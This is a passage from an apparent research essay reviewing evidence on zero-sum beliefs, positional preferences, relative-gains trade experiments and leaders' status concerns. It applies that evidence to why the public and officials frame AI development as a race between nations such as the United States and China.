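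Zero-sum beliefs can seem more closely linked to other opinions than they are when the survey questions overlap. Among people with no recent immigrants in the family, going from the lowest zero-sum score to the highest went with a rise of 0.17 in hostility to immigration, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Chinoy and colleagues left the citizenship question out of the zero-sum index, the figure fell to 0.07. Much of the original link existed because both measures included a question about foreigners in America. Surveys about AI will have to avoid the same problem. If a pollster measured zero-sum beliefs by asking about China, and then asked whether America should beat China at AI, the two answers would probably be correlated for the same reason.

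### Threat, scarcity and the lack of a second thought

The surveys measure zero-sum belief as a general outlook, while many psychologists study it as a judgement about a particular situation. In *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper argue that people hold both kinds of belief, and that each may shape the other. People who think life is zero-sum will notice zero-sum situations, and people who decide that trade, immigration and race relations are all zero-sum may come to think the same of life in general.

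Zero-sum beliefs about a particular situation are easier to change than general ones. In one study the review describes, men who perceived discrimination against men became more likely to think that women gain at men's expense, but they did not become more zero-sum in their view of society in general. So someone with a low score on a general scale could still come to see AI as zero-sum if the circumstances encouraged it.

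People are more likely to see a situation as zero-sum when they feel threatened. Negotiators who expect a competitive opponent are more likely to think that only one side can do well than those who expect a friendly one. Americans often believe that China gains at America's expense, but they are less likely to believe that it gains at the expense of countries in which they have no stake. Americans also became less likely to see relations with China as zero-sum when researchers reassured them that their country had the advantage.

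The experiment on China suggests that race messages might create zero-sum beliefs as well as appeal to people who already have them. A warning that China is about to overtake America in AI is a threat, and a threat may make people think that China's gain is their loss. To test whether zero-sum believers are more receptive to such a warning, researchers therefore have to measure the belief before showing anyone the warning. The message "we are ahead and should stay there" may encourage zero-sum thinking less than "they are catching up", even though both are about relative position.

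Scarcity has a similar effect. People tend to be more zero-sum when inflation is high or national income is low, and in experiments gloomy economic forecasts increased zero-sum thinking. Comparing oneself with richer people also strengthens the belief that success comes at others' expense, even without real scarcity.

The third cause the review gives is a lack of deliberation. Shoppers can see the money they spend, but the longer-term benefits of trade are harder to picture. People with training in economics are less likely to think that trade or immigration is zero-sum. Negotiators are also less prone to zero-sum beliefs when there are more than two parties, because they have to think about what each of the others wants. Most talk of an AI race is about two countries, which may make the race easier to see as zero-sum.

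### An uneven belief

In 2022 Roberts and Davidai found that people see others' gains as their own losses more readily than they see their own gains as others' losses. If resources were fixed, both would be true. The review also reports that people believe other countries gain at their own country's expense, but not that their own country gains at the expense of others.

So at least some of what researchers call zero-sum belief looks more like a fear of losing out than a theory about how much there is to share. Davidai and Tepper connect zero-sum belief with threat, since people are quicker to accept a zero-sum claim when it alarms them. Balietti and Marino-Fages describe the asymmetry as a kind of motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them. These explanations are compatible, because it is alarming to think that others are taking from you and comfortable to think that you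 are not taking from them.

An American who reasoned this way about AI would think that a Chinese lead must hurt America but that an American lead need not hurt China. She would see her own country's racing as defensive and struggle to understand why China felt threatened by it. The trade statement in Chinoy and colleagues' survey can't detect this asymmetry because it mentions no particular country. A survey on AI would need separate questions about what America loses when China advances and what China loses when America advances. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) finds that people tend to overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs are, which could make the misunderstanding worse.

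### From belief to behaviour

In Gavrilets and Seabright's model of how worldviews spread, individuals with a zero-sum worldview put more effort into competition and less into cooperation. Some experiments have found similar effects. Davidai and Tepper describe studies in which zero-sum beliefs about the workplace made people less willing to help their colleagues, and zero-sum beliefs about status made them more willing to use intimidation to get ahead.

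But people can also respond to a contest by staying out of it. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* reports a survey of 205 business students. Those with stronger zero-sum beliefs were more nervous about starting a negotiation and more likely to think that negotiating creates harmful conflict. They also felt more entitled to a good outcome, so they weren't simply modest. The correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.27.

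Most of the evidence on behaviour is correlational because zero-sum beliefs are hard to change experimentally. Balietti and Marino-Fages changed them in a preregistered experiment with 2,116 adults in the United Kingdom in August 2024. They asked a random half of the participants to write about a time in their education or work when someone had to lose out for someone else to succeed. Many wrote about jobs and promotions. The other half wrote about a time when several people could succeed without harming one another.

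Everyone then imagined being a neighbourhood leader, the head of a successful technology firm and an official in a country that had gained a trade advantage, and chose from a list of actions in each role. Both groups saw the same situations but different lists, so that one group thought about competition and the other about mutual benefit. Neither group read anything about charity, inequality or the policies that came up later.

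Participants who had recalled a loser scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on zero-sum beliefs than those who had recalled shared success. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and a shift of this size is real but fairly small. Because there was no neutral group, the experiment can't show whether recalling a loser strengthened zero-sum beliefs or recalling shared success weakened them.

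Each participant then had a £1 bonus and could share it with one of four charities that fight poverty abroad. Before deciding, half of each group learned where their household's income ranked in the world. The table shows how many people gave something. The shares for those who learned their rank are calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Recalled shared success | Recalled success at others' expense |
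|---|---|---|
| Did not learn their income rank | 83% | 76% |
| Learned their income rank | 80% | 81% |

Among the 1,050 people who did not learn their rank, the zero-sum tasks reduced the share who donated by almost seven percentage points. The average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 51p instead of 54p, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

A fall in donors this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Balietti and Marino-Fages tested several outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one result is a fluke. The finding still passed the usual 5% threshold after they corrected for the six outcomes in this half of the sample. It narrowly missed when they corrected for all twelve estimates in the full experiment. The result is reasonable evidence of an effect but needs replication.

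Learning one's income rank removed the effect. Most participants had underestimated their rank. On average, they placed themselves in the middle of the world's income distribution when they were well above it. Balietti and Marino-Fages suggest that people who think gains come at others' expense may feel responsible for the poor when they learn that they are rich by world standards. Another possibility is that they feel less threatened, as Americans seemed to when researchers assured them that their country was ahead of China. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

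### Policy views and a misleading correlation

The participants also rated, on ten-point scales, their support for redistributing income around the world, an international body to do it, globalisation, and migration from poorer countries. Those who had done the zero-sum tasks were two or three per cent less favourable to all four, but each of these differences could be due to chance. An effect of more than about half a point is unlikely, but the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out a smaller one.

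Balietti and Marino-Fages also compared people's scores without using the random assignment. In this comparison, people with stronger zero-sum beliefs were more supportive of global redistribution and of globalisation, even after the economists adjusted for age, education, politics and other characteristics. The experimental estimates had the opposite sign. Zero-sum beliefs were barely correlated with donations, although the experiment found an effect.

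One explanation is that people can agree with a zero-sum statement for different reasons. The questionnaire included the claim that a few people acquire their wealth at the expense of the many. Someone angry about inequality will probably agree with that and also support helping the world's poor. Remembering a lost promotion for a few minutes doesn't make people angry about global inequality, but it may make them more protective of their pound. People could also agree with zero-sum statements because they justify opinions about policy that they already hold.

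The lesson applies to polls on AI. Even if a poll found that people with zero-sum beliefs were more eager than others to race China, those beliefs might have no effect on their eagerness, or might even reduce it. Chinoy and colleagues' findings need the same caution, because their survey measured beliefs and policy views without changing either.

### How far this carries over to AI

Balietti and Marino-Fages's experiment supports the idea that a few minutes spent thinking about winners and losers can affect a later decision on another subject. If that holds more widely, zero-sum talk about trade or immigration could make people a little more competitive about AI, but no one can infer this from donations alone. Balietti and Marino-Fages did not ask about AI, China or any race, and a person could easily keep a pound from poor strangers but not want to defeat a powerful rival, or the reverse.

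For most citizens, supporting an AI policy is also more like answering a survey question than giving money away, since they can tell a pollster that America must win without paying anything. The most comparable results in the experiment are therefore those on stated policy views, which showed no clear change. Real messages about an AI race might have a larger effect because, as Balietti and Marino-Fages note, politicians usually attach zero-sum claims to a particular policy, while the experiment's tasks never mentioned one. But they might also have a smaller effect, because people would hear opposing arguments, which were absent from the online survey.

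Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same recall tasks, then showing them either a race message or an absolute-outcome message for the same AI policy. They could check whether the tasks affected responses to the race message more than responses to the other.

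## Will people give up gains to stay ahead of others?

A person with a positional preference will give up something to be ahead of others, which a zero-sum belief alone does not imply. Economists have tried to measure how many people would do this and how much they would give up, mostly by offering them hypothetical incomes and houses. Political scientists have offered them hypothetical trade deals.

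### A lower income and a higher rank

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway designed the best-known of these choices and published their results in 1998. They asked staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health which of two worlds they would rather live in, given the same prices in both:

- You earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000.
- You earn $100,000 a year and others earn $200,000.

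Respondents chose between two incomes. The higher one would buy twice as much but leave them poorer than the people around them. About half preferred the lower income.

The share of people who choose the lower income varies between surveys. In a later survey by Solnick and Hemenway, published in 2005, only 33% took the $50,000. They also multiplied every income by four, so that people chose between earning $200,000 while others earned $100,000 and earning $400,000 while others earned $800,000. This time 48% took the lower income.

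In the formula introduced earlier, λ is the weight a person puts on the gap between themselves and others. Anyone with a λ above about 0.29 should take the lower income in both versions, because multiplying all the incomes by the same number doesn't change which option the formula favors. But it evidently did affect people's choices. Perhaps an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty, so they mind less about giving up income for rank. If so, citizens of rich countries might find it easier than those of poor ones to give up some growth for a lead, though this is a guess.

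Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, thought that offering a choice between only two worlds was a flaw that could explain the whole result. Someone may take the $50,000 because he dislikes inequality, not because he wants to be ahead. The gap between him and everyone else is $25,000 in that world and $100,000 in the other. He might have preferred equal incomes to either, but Solnick and Hemenway didn't offer them.

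Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, did offer them. Her preregistered survey is the closest thing to a replication, with complete answers from 1,119 people in a representative American sample. In the version with the lowest incomes, they chose between three worlds:

- You earn $2,000 a month and others earn $2,300.
- You earn $1,700 and others earn $1,700.
- You earn $1,700 and others earn $1,400.

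People who care only about their own income and their lead over others have no reason to choose equal incomes, because they could have the same $1,700 and also be ahead. Those who choose equality must want it for some other reason, such as fairness. Mageli asked the same kind of question about four other things.

| | Most for yourself, but less than others | Less for yourself, but more than others | Less for yourself, and the same as others |
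|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the SAT, a university entrance test | 27% | 55% | 19% |
| Income | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| House size | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Paid holiday | 42% | 25% | 34% |
| Flat size | 47% | 22% | 31% |

Celse seems to have been partly right. For houses, more people wanted equality than wanted to be ahead, and a survey with two options would have counted some of those who wanted equality as positional. But 43% still chose to be ahead on income when they could have had equality by giving up the same amount. That is more than the 33% in Solnick and Hemenway's later survey, although Mageli's respondents had to give up only 15% of their income to be ahead, while Solnick and Hemenway's had to give up half.

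She also varied the size of the incomes. The share who chose to be ahead rose from 40% at the lowest incomes to 45% at the highest, a smaller rise than Solnick and Hemenway found. Older people were less likely to choose to be ahead on test scores and homes, which resembles the age pattern in zero-sum beliefs.

People were also more positional about income when choosing for an imaginary grandchild (46%) than for themselves (39%). Mageli suggests that people dislike looking envious and find it easier to admit wanting a high rank for someone else. If she is right, they may be even more willing to admit wanting their country to be ahead, because patriotism is more socially acceptable than envy.

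### Safety and health

The economist Robin Hanson complained that his colleague Robert Frank, who wanted to tax wasteful competition for status, had no evidence about which activities were most competitive. Hanson later found some and quoted it in an apologetic blog post, *Mea Culpa*. In Solnick and Hemenway's first survey, attractiveness and intelligence were among the things people most wanted to have more of than other people did, and holiday time was the least positional good. In their later survey, health and safety were among the least positional subjects. A random sample of Swedes cared a lot about relative position for income and cars, but not for leisure or car safety.

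A driver may want a better car than his neighbour's, but he doesn't seem willing to accept a worse crash rating just so that his neighbour's is worse still. Similarly, Solnick and Hemenway found that people were less positional about things they wanted to avoid, such as potholes and painful dental work, than about things they wanted to have, such as restaurant meals.

The differences between goods are a matter of degree. *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) found that relative position mattered even for holidays and insurance, and that absolute amounts mattered even for cars and houses. People who don't want to be ahead of others on health may want equality rather than the best health they can get. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Celse, 2021) notes earlier evidence that people prefer to be healthy even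 if others are healthier, but most participants in its own survey made egalitarian choices.

This suggests that people may judge an AI catastrophe more by absolute outcomes than they judge prosperity or technological prestige, because a catastrophe is a matter of safety and something they want to avoid. If so, positional preferences would influence their response to a message about disaster less than their response to one about economic growth. Another, simpler reason to expect this is that no country would be ahead after a disaster that killed everyone.

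Surveys about personal safety have not established this, because they concern harms that happen to some people and not to others, while an AI catastrophe might happen to everyone at once. Solnick and Hemenway also found that people were more positional about public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than about private ones. National AI policy involves both safety and public goods, so their results support opposite predictions about it. A researcher could test the hypothesis by asking people to choose between a 2% risk of disaster for their own country and 1% for a rival, or 4% for their own country and 8% for the rival. The same people could then choose between two rates of economic growth.

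Even if the hypothesis is right, people may still sacrifice safety for a lead. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that wasteful competition arises because relative position matters more for some things than for others. Suppose a worker takes a dangerous job because it pays more, and so rises in the income ranking. If everyone does the same, they are all in more danger and nobody has moved up. They gave up safety, which they valued for its own sake and not for being safer than their neighbours, to compete for income, where rank mattered to them.

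Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from this kind of reasoning that health and safety rules might be worth twice as much as economists usually estimate, because the rules protect everyone without making anyone fall behind. *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a response to Frank and Sunstein, challenges that conclusion. Whatever the right figure for workplaces, the same reasoning applies to AI. Citizens who care about catastrophe in purely absolute terms could still accept a higher risk of it than they would like if they also want their country to be first.

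### Is it really rank that people want?

People may choose the lower income because they expect it to give them a higher standard of living, rather than because they value rank. Solnick and Hemenway told people that prices were the same in both worlds, but this is hard to take in. Some things, such as houses with a view, are in fixed supply and go to the highest bidder. You could probably buy one if you earned $50,000 in a town where everyone else earned $25,000, but probably not if you earned $100,000 and everyone else earned $200,000.

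A high rank may also bring power or opportunities. The SAT was the most positional item in Mageli's survey because good universities have a limited number of places. A score of 1,300 when the average is 1,200 is therefore more useful than a score of 1,400 when the average is 1,500. People may choose the lower score because they want to get in, even if they don't enjoy beating others.

The choices are hypothetical, too. Mageli paid everyone the same whatever they answered, and she recommends repeating the experiment with real stakes. The economist Nicolas Bottan and his co-author came closer to real stakes by surveying 1,100 American medical students who were ranking the places where they wanted to do their hospital training. They gave the students information that changed the students' beliefs about the cost of living in different cities and how their incomes would compare with other people's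 there.

The students cared about relative income as well as the cost of living, so neither hypothetical choices nor prices can fully explain their preference. But the preference varied a good deal with whether a student was in a relationship, and the results fit a mixture of concern with rank and expectations about dating. Some of the apparent desire to be ahead is probably a desire for the benefits that come with being ahead.

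For a country, one of those things is security, so experiments on nations are ambiguous in the same way.

### From neighbours to nations

In 1990 the political economist Robert Reich asked several groups, including students, bankers and economists, to choose between two economic futures. In one, the American economy would grow by 25% over ten years and the Japanese economy by 75%. In the other, both would grow by roughly 10%, with Japan only slightly ahead. As the story is usually told, most people in every group except the economists chose slower growth for both.

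Reich's story is poor evidence because he was questioning whoever was available, at a time when many Americans were worried about Japan. The answers are also hard to interpret. America doesn't come first in either future, so the people who chose slow growth were choosing to be less far behind rather than ahead. They might also have feared that Japan would dominate American markets if it grew three times as fast.

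Political scientists later ran proper experiments on trade, in which they described an agreement or policy and varied who gained from it. Yeung and Quek (2022) discuss three of these in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* before reporting their own.

Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) gave Americans twelve sets of imaginary scenarios that varied in how much the United States gained compared with its partner, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. A sizeable share of respondents judged trade much as realists say states do, by how their country's gains compared with its partner's. Support for trade restrictions was strongest when the United States lost ground to a country that was both rich and hostile. That looks more like fear than a desire to win, since someone who only wanted to win would also mind losing to an ally.

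Rousseau (2002) asked undergraduates at four American universities, and separately a sample of the public in Virginia, about an agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. Only the other country's name varied. People were more willing to accept the deal with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons, so military danger can't easily explain the difference. Respondents may have been thinking of economic competition. Rousseau gave no group an equal deal to consider, so his experiment measures how people feel about different partners but not how much they dislike a smaller share.

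Mutz and Kim (2017) told a national sample of Americans about a trade policy that would create jobs in the United States. They held the American gain constant and varied whether the partner country gained or lost jobs. On average, the partner's outcome did not affect support for the policy. People supported it as long as it was good for American jobs, as we would expect if most of them cared only about absolute outcomes.

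Some respondents did object to the partner's gain. Those with zero-sum views of trade and employment were more opposed to a policy that created jobs in both countries, and so were those high in **social dominance orientation**, a preference for hierarchy between groups. Zero-sum believers may have suspected that jobs created abroad would take jobs away at home, despite what the researchers said. People high in social dominance orientation have something closer to a positional preference on behalf of their country, and may dislike the policy because it doesn't raise America above its partner.

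Of all the trade experiments, Mutz and Kim's comes closest to showing that these dispositions affect how people respond to information about who gains. But they measured the dispositions instead of changing them, and the people who objected also tended to be Republicans, so party loyalty or something else Republicans share might explain part of the difference. An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. When America gains jobs and its partner loses them, some people may be pleased to see America pull ahead while others are sorry for the foreign workers.

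### When the other side loses

Yeung and Quek designed their experiment to separate those two reactions. In August 2018, early in the trade war between the United States and China, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read about one of two policies on trade with either China or an unnamed "Country X". One policy would remove import limits and make both Americans and that country's citizens better off. The other would impose import limits and make Americans better off but that country's citizens worse off.

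Half of each group read one more sentence. For the policy that benefited both sides, it said the partner's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. For the policy that hurt the partner, it said the partner's citizens would lose significantly more than Americans gained. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

| Policy | Partner | Average support without the extra sentence | Average support with it |
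|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain (extra sentence: the partner gains more) | China | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Both gain (extra sentence: the partner gains more) | Country X | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| America gains and the partner loses (extra sentence: the partner loses more than America gains) | China | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| America gains and the partner loses (extra sentence: the partner loses more than America gains) | Country X | 3.4 | 2.6 |

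When both sides gained, people supported the policy less if China gained more. Support fell by 0.7 points, about a third of a standard deviation, and the share who favoured the policy fell by about 11 percentage points. Americans would have been equally well off in both versions, so these respondents were reacting to China's larger gain. With Country X, the drop was less than half as large and could be due to chance.

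People liked import limits less when they read that the other side would lose heavily, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply wanted the widest possible lead. The share in favour fell by about 15 points when the partner was Country X and by about 8 points when it was China, although the result for China is less certain on this measure than on the full scale.

Yeung and Quek attribute the difference to people's wish to think well of themselves. Rejecting a deal because China would gain more takes nothing away from anyone in China, but supporting import limits that hurt Chinese citizens does harm, and most people don't like to see themselves as someone who harms others. The respondents' explanations fit this account. After reading about heavier Chinese losses, people were 16 percentage points more likely to give a reason that concerned other people's welfare and 16 points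 less likely to give a selfish one. Most of those who mentioned others said they didn't want to hurt foreign citizens.

They could also have feared that China would retaliate. But people in this group didn't mention retaliation more often than the others, and cautious respondents, who should have feared it most, weren't consistently more opposed. Concern for the world as a whole is harder to rule out. If the partner loses more than America gains, the policy makes the world poorer, and some people may object to that even if they don't much mind which country loses.

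The experiment also gives less support than Yeung and Quek suggest for their conclusion that people want to gain more than their trading partner when both sides gain. None of their respondents read about a deal in which America gained more. Yeung and Quek compared responses to a deal in which China gained much more with responses to one that didn't specify who gained more. People may dislike being behind without wanting to be ahead, just as many of Mageli's respondents would have been content with equality. A survey in which people choose between an American and a Chinese lead in AI has the same problem unless parity is also an option.

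Even in the version that favoured China most, average support for removing import limits was 3.7, above the midpoint of the scale. On average, people leaned towards a deal that gave China the bigger share and away from import limits that would have hurt China more than they helped America. This hardly suggests that people would accept any loss, however large, to beat a rival, though part of the result may reflect a preference for free trade, since the two policies differ in more than which country benefits more.

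The concern with China's share was stronger among nationalists, foreign-policy hawks and Republicans. But even when Yeung and Quek excluded Republicans, learning that China would gain more reduced support for the deal from 4.7 to 4.1.

These results suggest that sympathy may not restrain an AI race. Yeung and Quek's respondents held back when they had to picture citizens of the other country becoming worse off, but slogans about winning the race don't usually mention those people. If the same psychology applies to AI, such a slogan would appeal to people's wish not to fall behind without making them uncomfortable about the losers. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence to the slogan about what would happen to ordinary people in China.

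### A rival that is catching up

People may object to a partner's larger share because they expect it to cause problems later. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) tested this with parallel surveys of 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese in the winter of 2020–21. Both samples were representative in age, gender and region.

All participants read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. Some also saw a forecast, with a graph, of the two countries' economies up to 2030. It showed their own country either pulling ahead or being overtaken. Most versions didn't name the other country, but one group of Americans and one group of Chinese participants saw China overtaking the United States. People then rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

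| Forecast | Average support, United States | Average support, China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| An unnamed country overtakes one's own | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China overtakes the United States | 0.1 | about 0.6 |

People were less willing to trade after learning that their country was falling behind an unnamed one, and this effect was larger among Americans. Learning that their own country was pulling ahead made no clear difference in either group.

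The fall from 0.7 to 0.1 is a substantial shift of 0.6 points on a scale that runs from −2 to 2. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a drop of 86%, which sounds as though almost every supporter changed sides, but the percentage is so large mostly because the starting value is close to zero. They also excluded people who answered "don't know", who made up more than a quarter of the Americans.

It isn't clear how much of the shift is due to the prospect of being overtaken. No group read about a trade agreement with China without also reading the forecast, so some of the fall may reflect what Americans already thought of China. The Chinese results strengthen this doubt, because naming the United States as the rival seems to have put respondents off. Those who saw China overtaking the United States had good reason to feel secure, yet they were the least enthusiastic of the Chinese groups.

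Nguyen and colleagues found that people who read forecasts of decline expected their country to benefit less from the international order, which explained some of their opposition to trade. These people are worried about what their country will eventually have in absolute terms. The published version, *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (2024), likewise concludes that citizens of a rising power support cooperation more than citizens of a declining one.

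The asymmetry in these surveys fits the earlier suggestion that "they are catching up" is a more provocative message than "we are ahead". But the surveys measured whether people would sign a trade agreement, and someone who doesn't want to trade with a rising rival may not want a dangerous race with one either.

### Why trade is an imperfect guide to AI

Frank treats armaments as more dependent on comparison with a rival than ordinary consumption is, because if two countries both double their missiles, neither gains a military advantage and both have less money for everything else. If they both double their car production, both have twice as many cars. Yeung and Quek cite earlier work for the related argument that relative gains matter less in economic affairs than in security.

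AI has uses of both kinds. A system that finds new medicines is more like the cars, and one that finds weaknesses in an enemy's defences is more like the missiles. We can probably learn something from the trade experiments about how people would react to sharing the economic benefits of AI, but we may greatly underestimate how much people care about a lead in military AI if we rely on the same experiments. Someone could be happy for China to gain more from a trade deal but appalled if China had the better weapons.

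Sympathy for the other side may also be weaker in an AI race. Yeung and Quek described effects on citizens, and they suggest that describing effects on countries might produce different results. Most talk of an AI race is about countries. A Chinese military laboratory that finishes second is also harder to feel sorry for than Chinese workers who lose their jobs to American import limits.

The danger of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, is a reason to care less about who is ahead. A bad trade policy makes people poorer, but it doesn't threaten to kill the citizens of both countries. None of the trade experiments included a disaster that both sides would share, so they can't show whether the prospect of one would make people care less.

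Refusing to cooperate also has different consequences in trade and in AI. An American who rejects a trade deal can stop China from getting the larger gain it would have brought. If he rejects an agreement to develop AI carefully, China can carry on building its own systems, perhaps faster than before. He also mainly accepts added risk for a chance at the lead, whereas the people in Solnick and Hemenway's survey chose whether to give up income. Someone willing to give up half his income to be richer than his neighbours might not accept even a slightly higher chance of disaster to be ahead of China, while people who care nothing for rank might accept it out of fear. Polls that ask people to weigh an AI lead directly against safety come closer to measuring how they would make that choice.

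## Why do political and company leaders talk about AI as a race?

The trade experiments show how ordinary people react when someone tells them which country is gaining more. With AI, they hear this mostly from politicians, officials and the heads of technology companies. These leaders may talk about a race because they care about status themselves, because they are responding to voters and donors, or because it helps them win a contract or defeat a law. One person could have all of these motives and also believe that a rival's lead would be dangerous.

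### Public and private words

Examples of leaders describing AI as a race are easy to find. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2025), quotes Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Vance added that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. A month later, OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives more examples. The Trump administration began its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any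 other nation set the global standard.

These statements are weak evidence of motive, because the speakers risked almost nothing by making them. Vance would have had reason to say the same thing whether he wanted national glory, wanted votes, wanted to please donors or was afraid of China. Bessent's post wasn't even a good guide to what he was doing. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, which he would lead.

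Private documents are more useful than public statements. The lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI made public some emails from OpenAI's early years. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking humans do. They mentioned Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship.

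So the founders were thinking about who would be first even with no voters to impress, and the rival they had in mind was another company. But they were still trying to persuade one another. Altman wanted Musk's support, and a warning about Google was likely to appeal to Musk.

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman named a different rival when he spoke to American intelligence officials in 2017. He told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

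*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a shift in what the laboratories say in public, from shared progress towards rivalry with China. Its main example is Altman, who presented AI in 2023 as a project to benefit everyone, but in a 2024 Washington Post article as a contest between nations. He had already made the argument about China to officials in 2017, so his views may have changed less than his audience did. He could also have believed both messages all along, hoping that everyone would benefit from AI while fearing what China would do with it.

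### Are leaders especially sensitive to status?

People who seek high office may care more about rank than most people do. In a 2010 experiment, reported in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon, 2015), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon tested how officials respond to a threat to their status. He recruited 77 senior civil servants and military officers who were taking a course at Harvard, and 64 people from the Boston area with similar demographics.

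Renshon randomly assigned each participant to write for a few minutes about how they might lose the respect of their colleagues, how they might gain status at work, or what a typical working day was like. The participants then played a game about a war over an island. They began with half the island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. On every turn they could stop and keep the value of their remaining soldiers, or send up to 15 of them to capture more land. Anyone who captured the whole island would win $200. Renshon rigged the game so that players lost land in every round, so nobody won the prize. The number of soldiers they sent showed how long they would persist with a losing policy.

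People who had written about losing status spent more on average than those who had written about a typical day, but the difference could be due to chance. Powerful people spent less than those with little power after writing about losing status, but about the same after writing about a typical day. This pattern was clearer when Renshon measured how much authority each person had than when he compared the officials with the Bostonians.

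In the paper, only the less powerful people made worse decisions when their status was threatened, so the abstract is too general in claiming strong evidence that the fear of losing status impairs decisions. Power seems to have protected people from the effects of the threat, which fits poorly with the view that leaders talk about an AI race because they can't bear to fall behind.

Renshon replies that leaders don't always feel powerful, and that a president who thinks his country is in decline may react to a threat as the less powerful participants did. That is plausible, but he didn't test it. His participants thought about their own standing among colleagues, not their country's standing in the world, and each combination of group and essay had only about 24 people.

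Renshon argues in *Status Deficits and War* (2016) that a state can raise its status by fighting. In his book *Fighting for Status*, he adds that states compare themselves with a changing group of peers, which would explain why Americans worry more about China's progress in AI than about France's.

Other research links concern about relative status to starting international conflicts, but Renshon acknowledges that the reason could be psychological or strategic. A government may want a high rank because other governments will defer to it, even if its leader takes no personal pleasure in the rank. Leaders also differ, and in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Renshon's book, the political scientist Kathleen Powers argued that he could have paid more attention to the personalities of the leaders in his historical cases.

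Experiments on ordinary citizens can also help us understand leaders, if leaders resemble the public. In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined whether they do by collecting experiments run on both ordinary people and elites, who were mostly politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the two groups' responses showed a statistically significant difference in only 19 of his 162 comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests.

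Kertzer also compared elite and public opinion on foreign policy in surveys taken between 1975 and 2018. The correlation was as low as 0.38 in one survey, but at least 0.76 in all of them after he adjusted for demographic differences between the two groups. Much of the gap between leaders and citizens therefore seems to come from who becomes a leader, and might exist even if those people had never held power.

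Guntermann and Lenz found a weakness in the comparison of experiments. Most of the messages and scenarios barely changed anyone's answers, and two groups that both ignore a message will look alike. The public clearly responded in only 28 cases, and elites responded significantly differently in 12 of them. That share is probably too high, because choosing cases in which one group's answers changed a lot makes a gap between the groups more likely. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a message about losing the AI race affects senators and their constituents in the same way. The heads of AI companies could respond differently from both.

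### Prestige and the race to the moon

President Kennedy chose the goal of the American moon programme for the sake of prestige. On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first human into space, he sent a memo to Vice President Johnson. He asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets by putting a laboratory in space, sending a rocket around the moon or landing a man there. He also asked if any other space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

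Kennedy started with the wish to win and then looked for a suitable contest, rather than asking what scientists or generals needed. *Status Threat, Campaign Rhetoric, and US Foreign Policy* (Schulman, 2025) notes that he often worried about the cost and admitted in private in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space". At its peak, the Apollo programme took nearly 7% of federal discretionary spending.

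Kennedy's memo is better evidence than a speech because he wrote it to get advice, but it doesn't show why he wanted prestige. Schulman thinks he wanted it partly because he was a committed Cold Warrior and a success in space would impress foreign countries with the American system. He was also under pressure at home, partly because he had told voters in his 1960 campaign that the country was falling behind. The memo is therefore consistent with both a response to voters who demanded national status and a personal concern with rank.

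### Do voters reward talk of falling behind?

Presidents have some reason to fear that voters will blame them for a loss of national standing. According to Schulman's summary, *International Status Concerns and Domestic Support for Political Leaders* (Powers and Renshon, 2023) found that the public punishes presidents for incidents that reduce national status. A challenger can take advantage of this by blaming the incumbent for the country's decline.

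In 2023 Schulman asked 2,283 Americans to read about an imaginary presidential candidate who supported improving either technological innovation or the military. In half the cases, the candidate also linked the issue to American decline. The candidate never promised to do anything, but 49% of those who read about technology and decline thought the candidate had promised to spend more, compared with 43% of those who read about technology alone. For the military, the figures were 57% and 49%.

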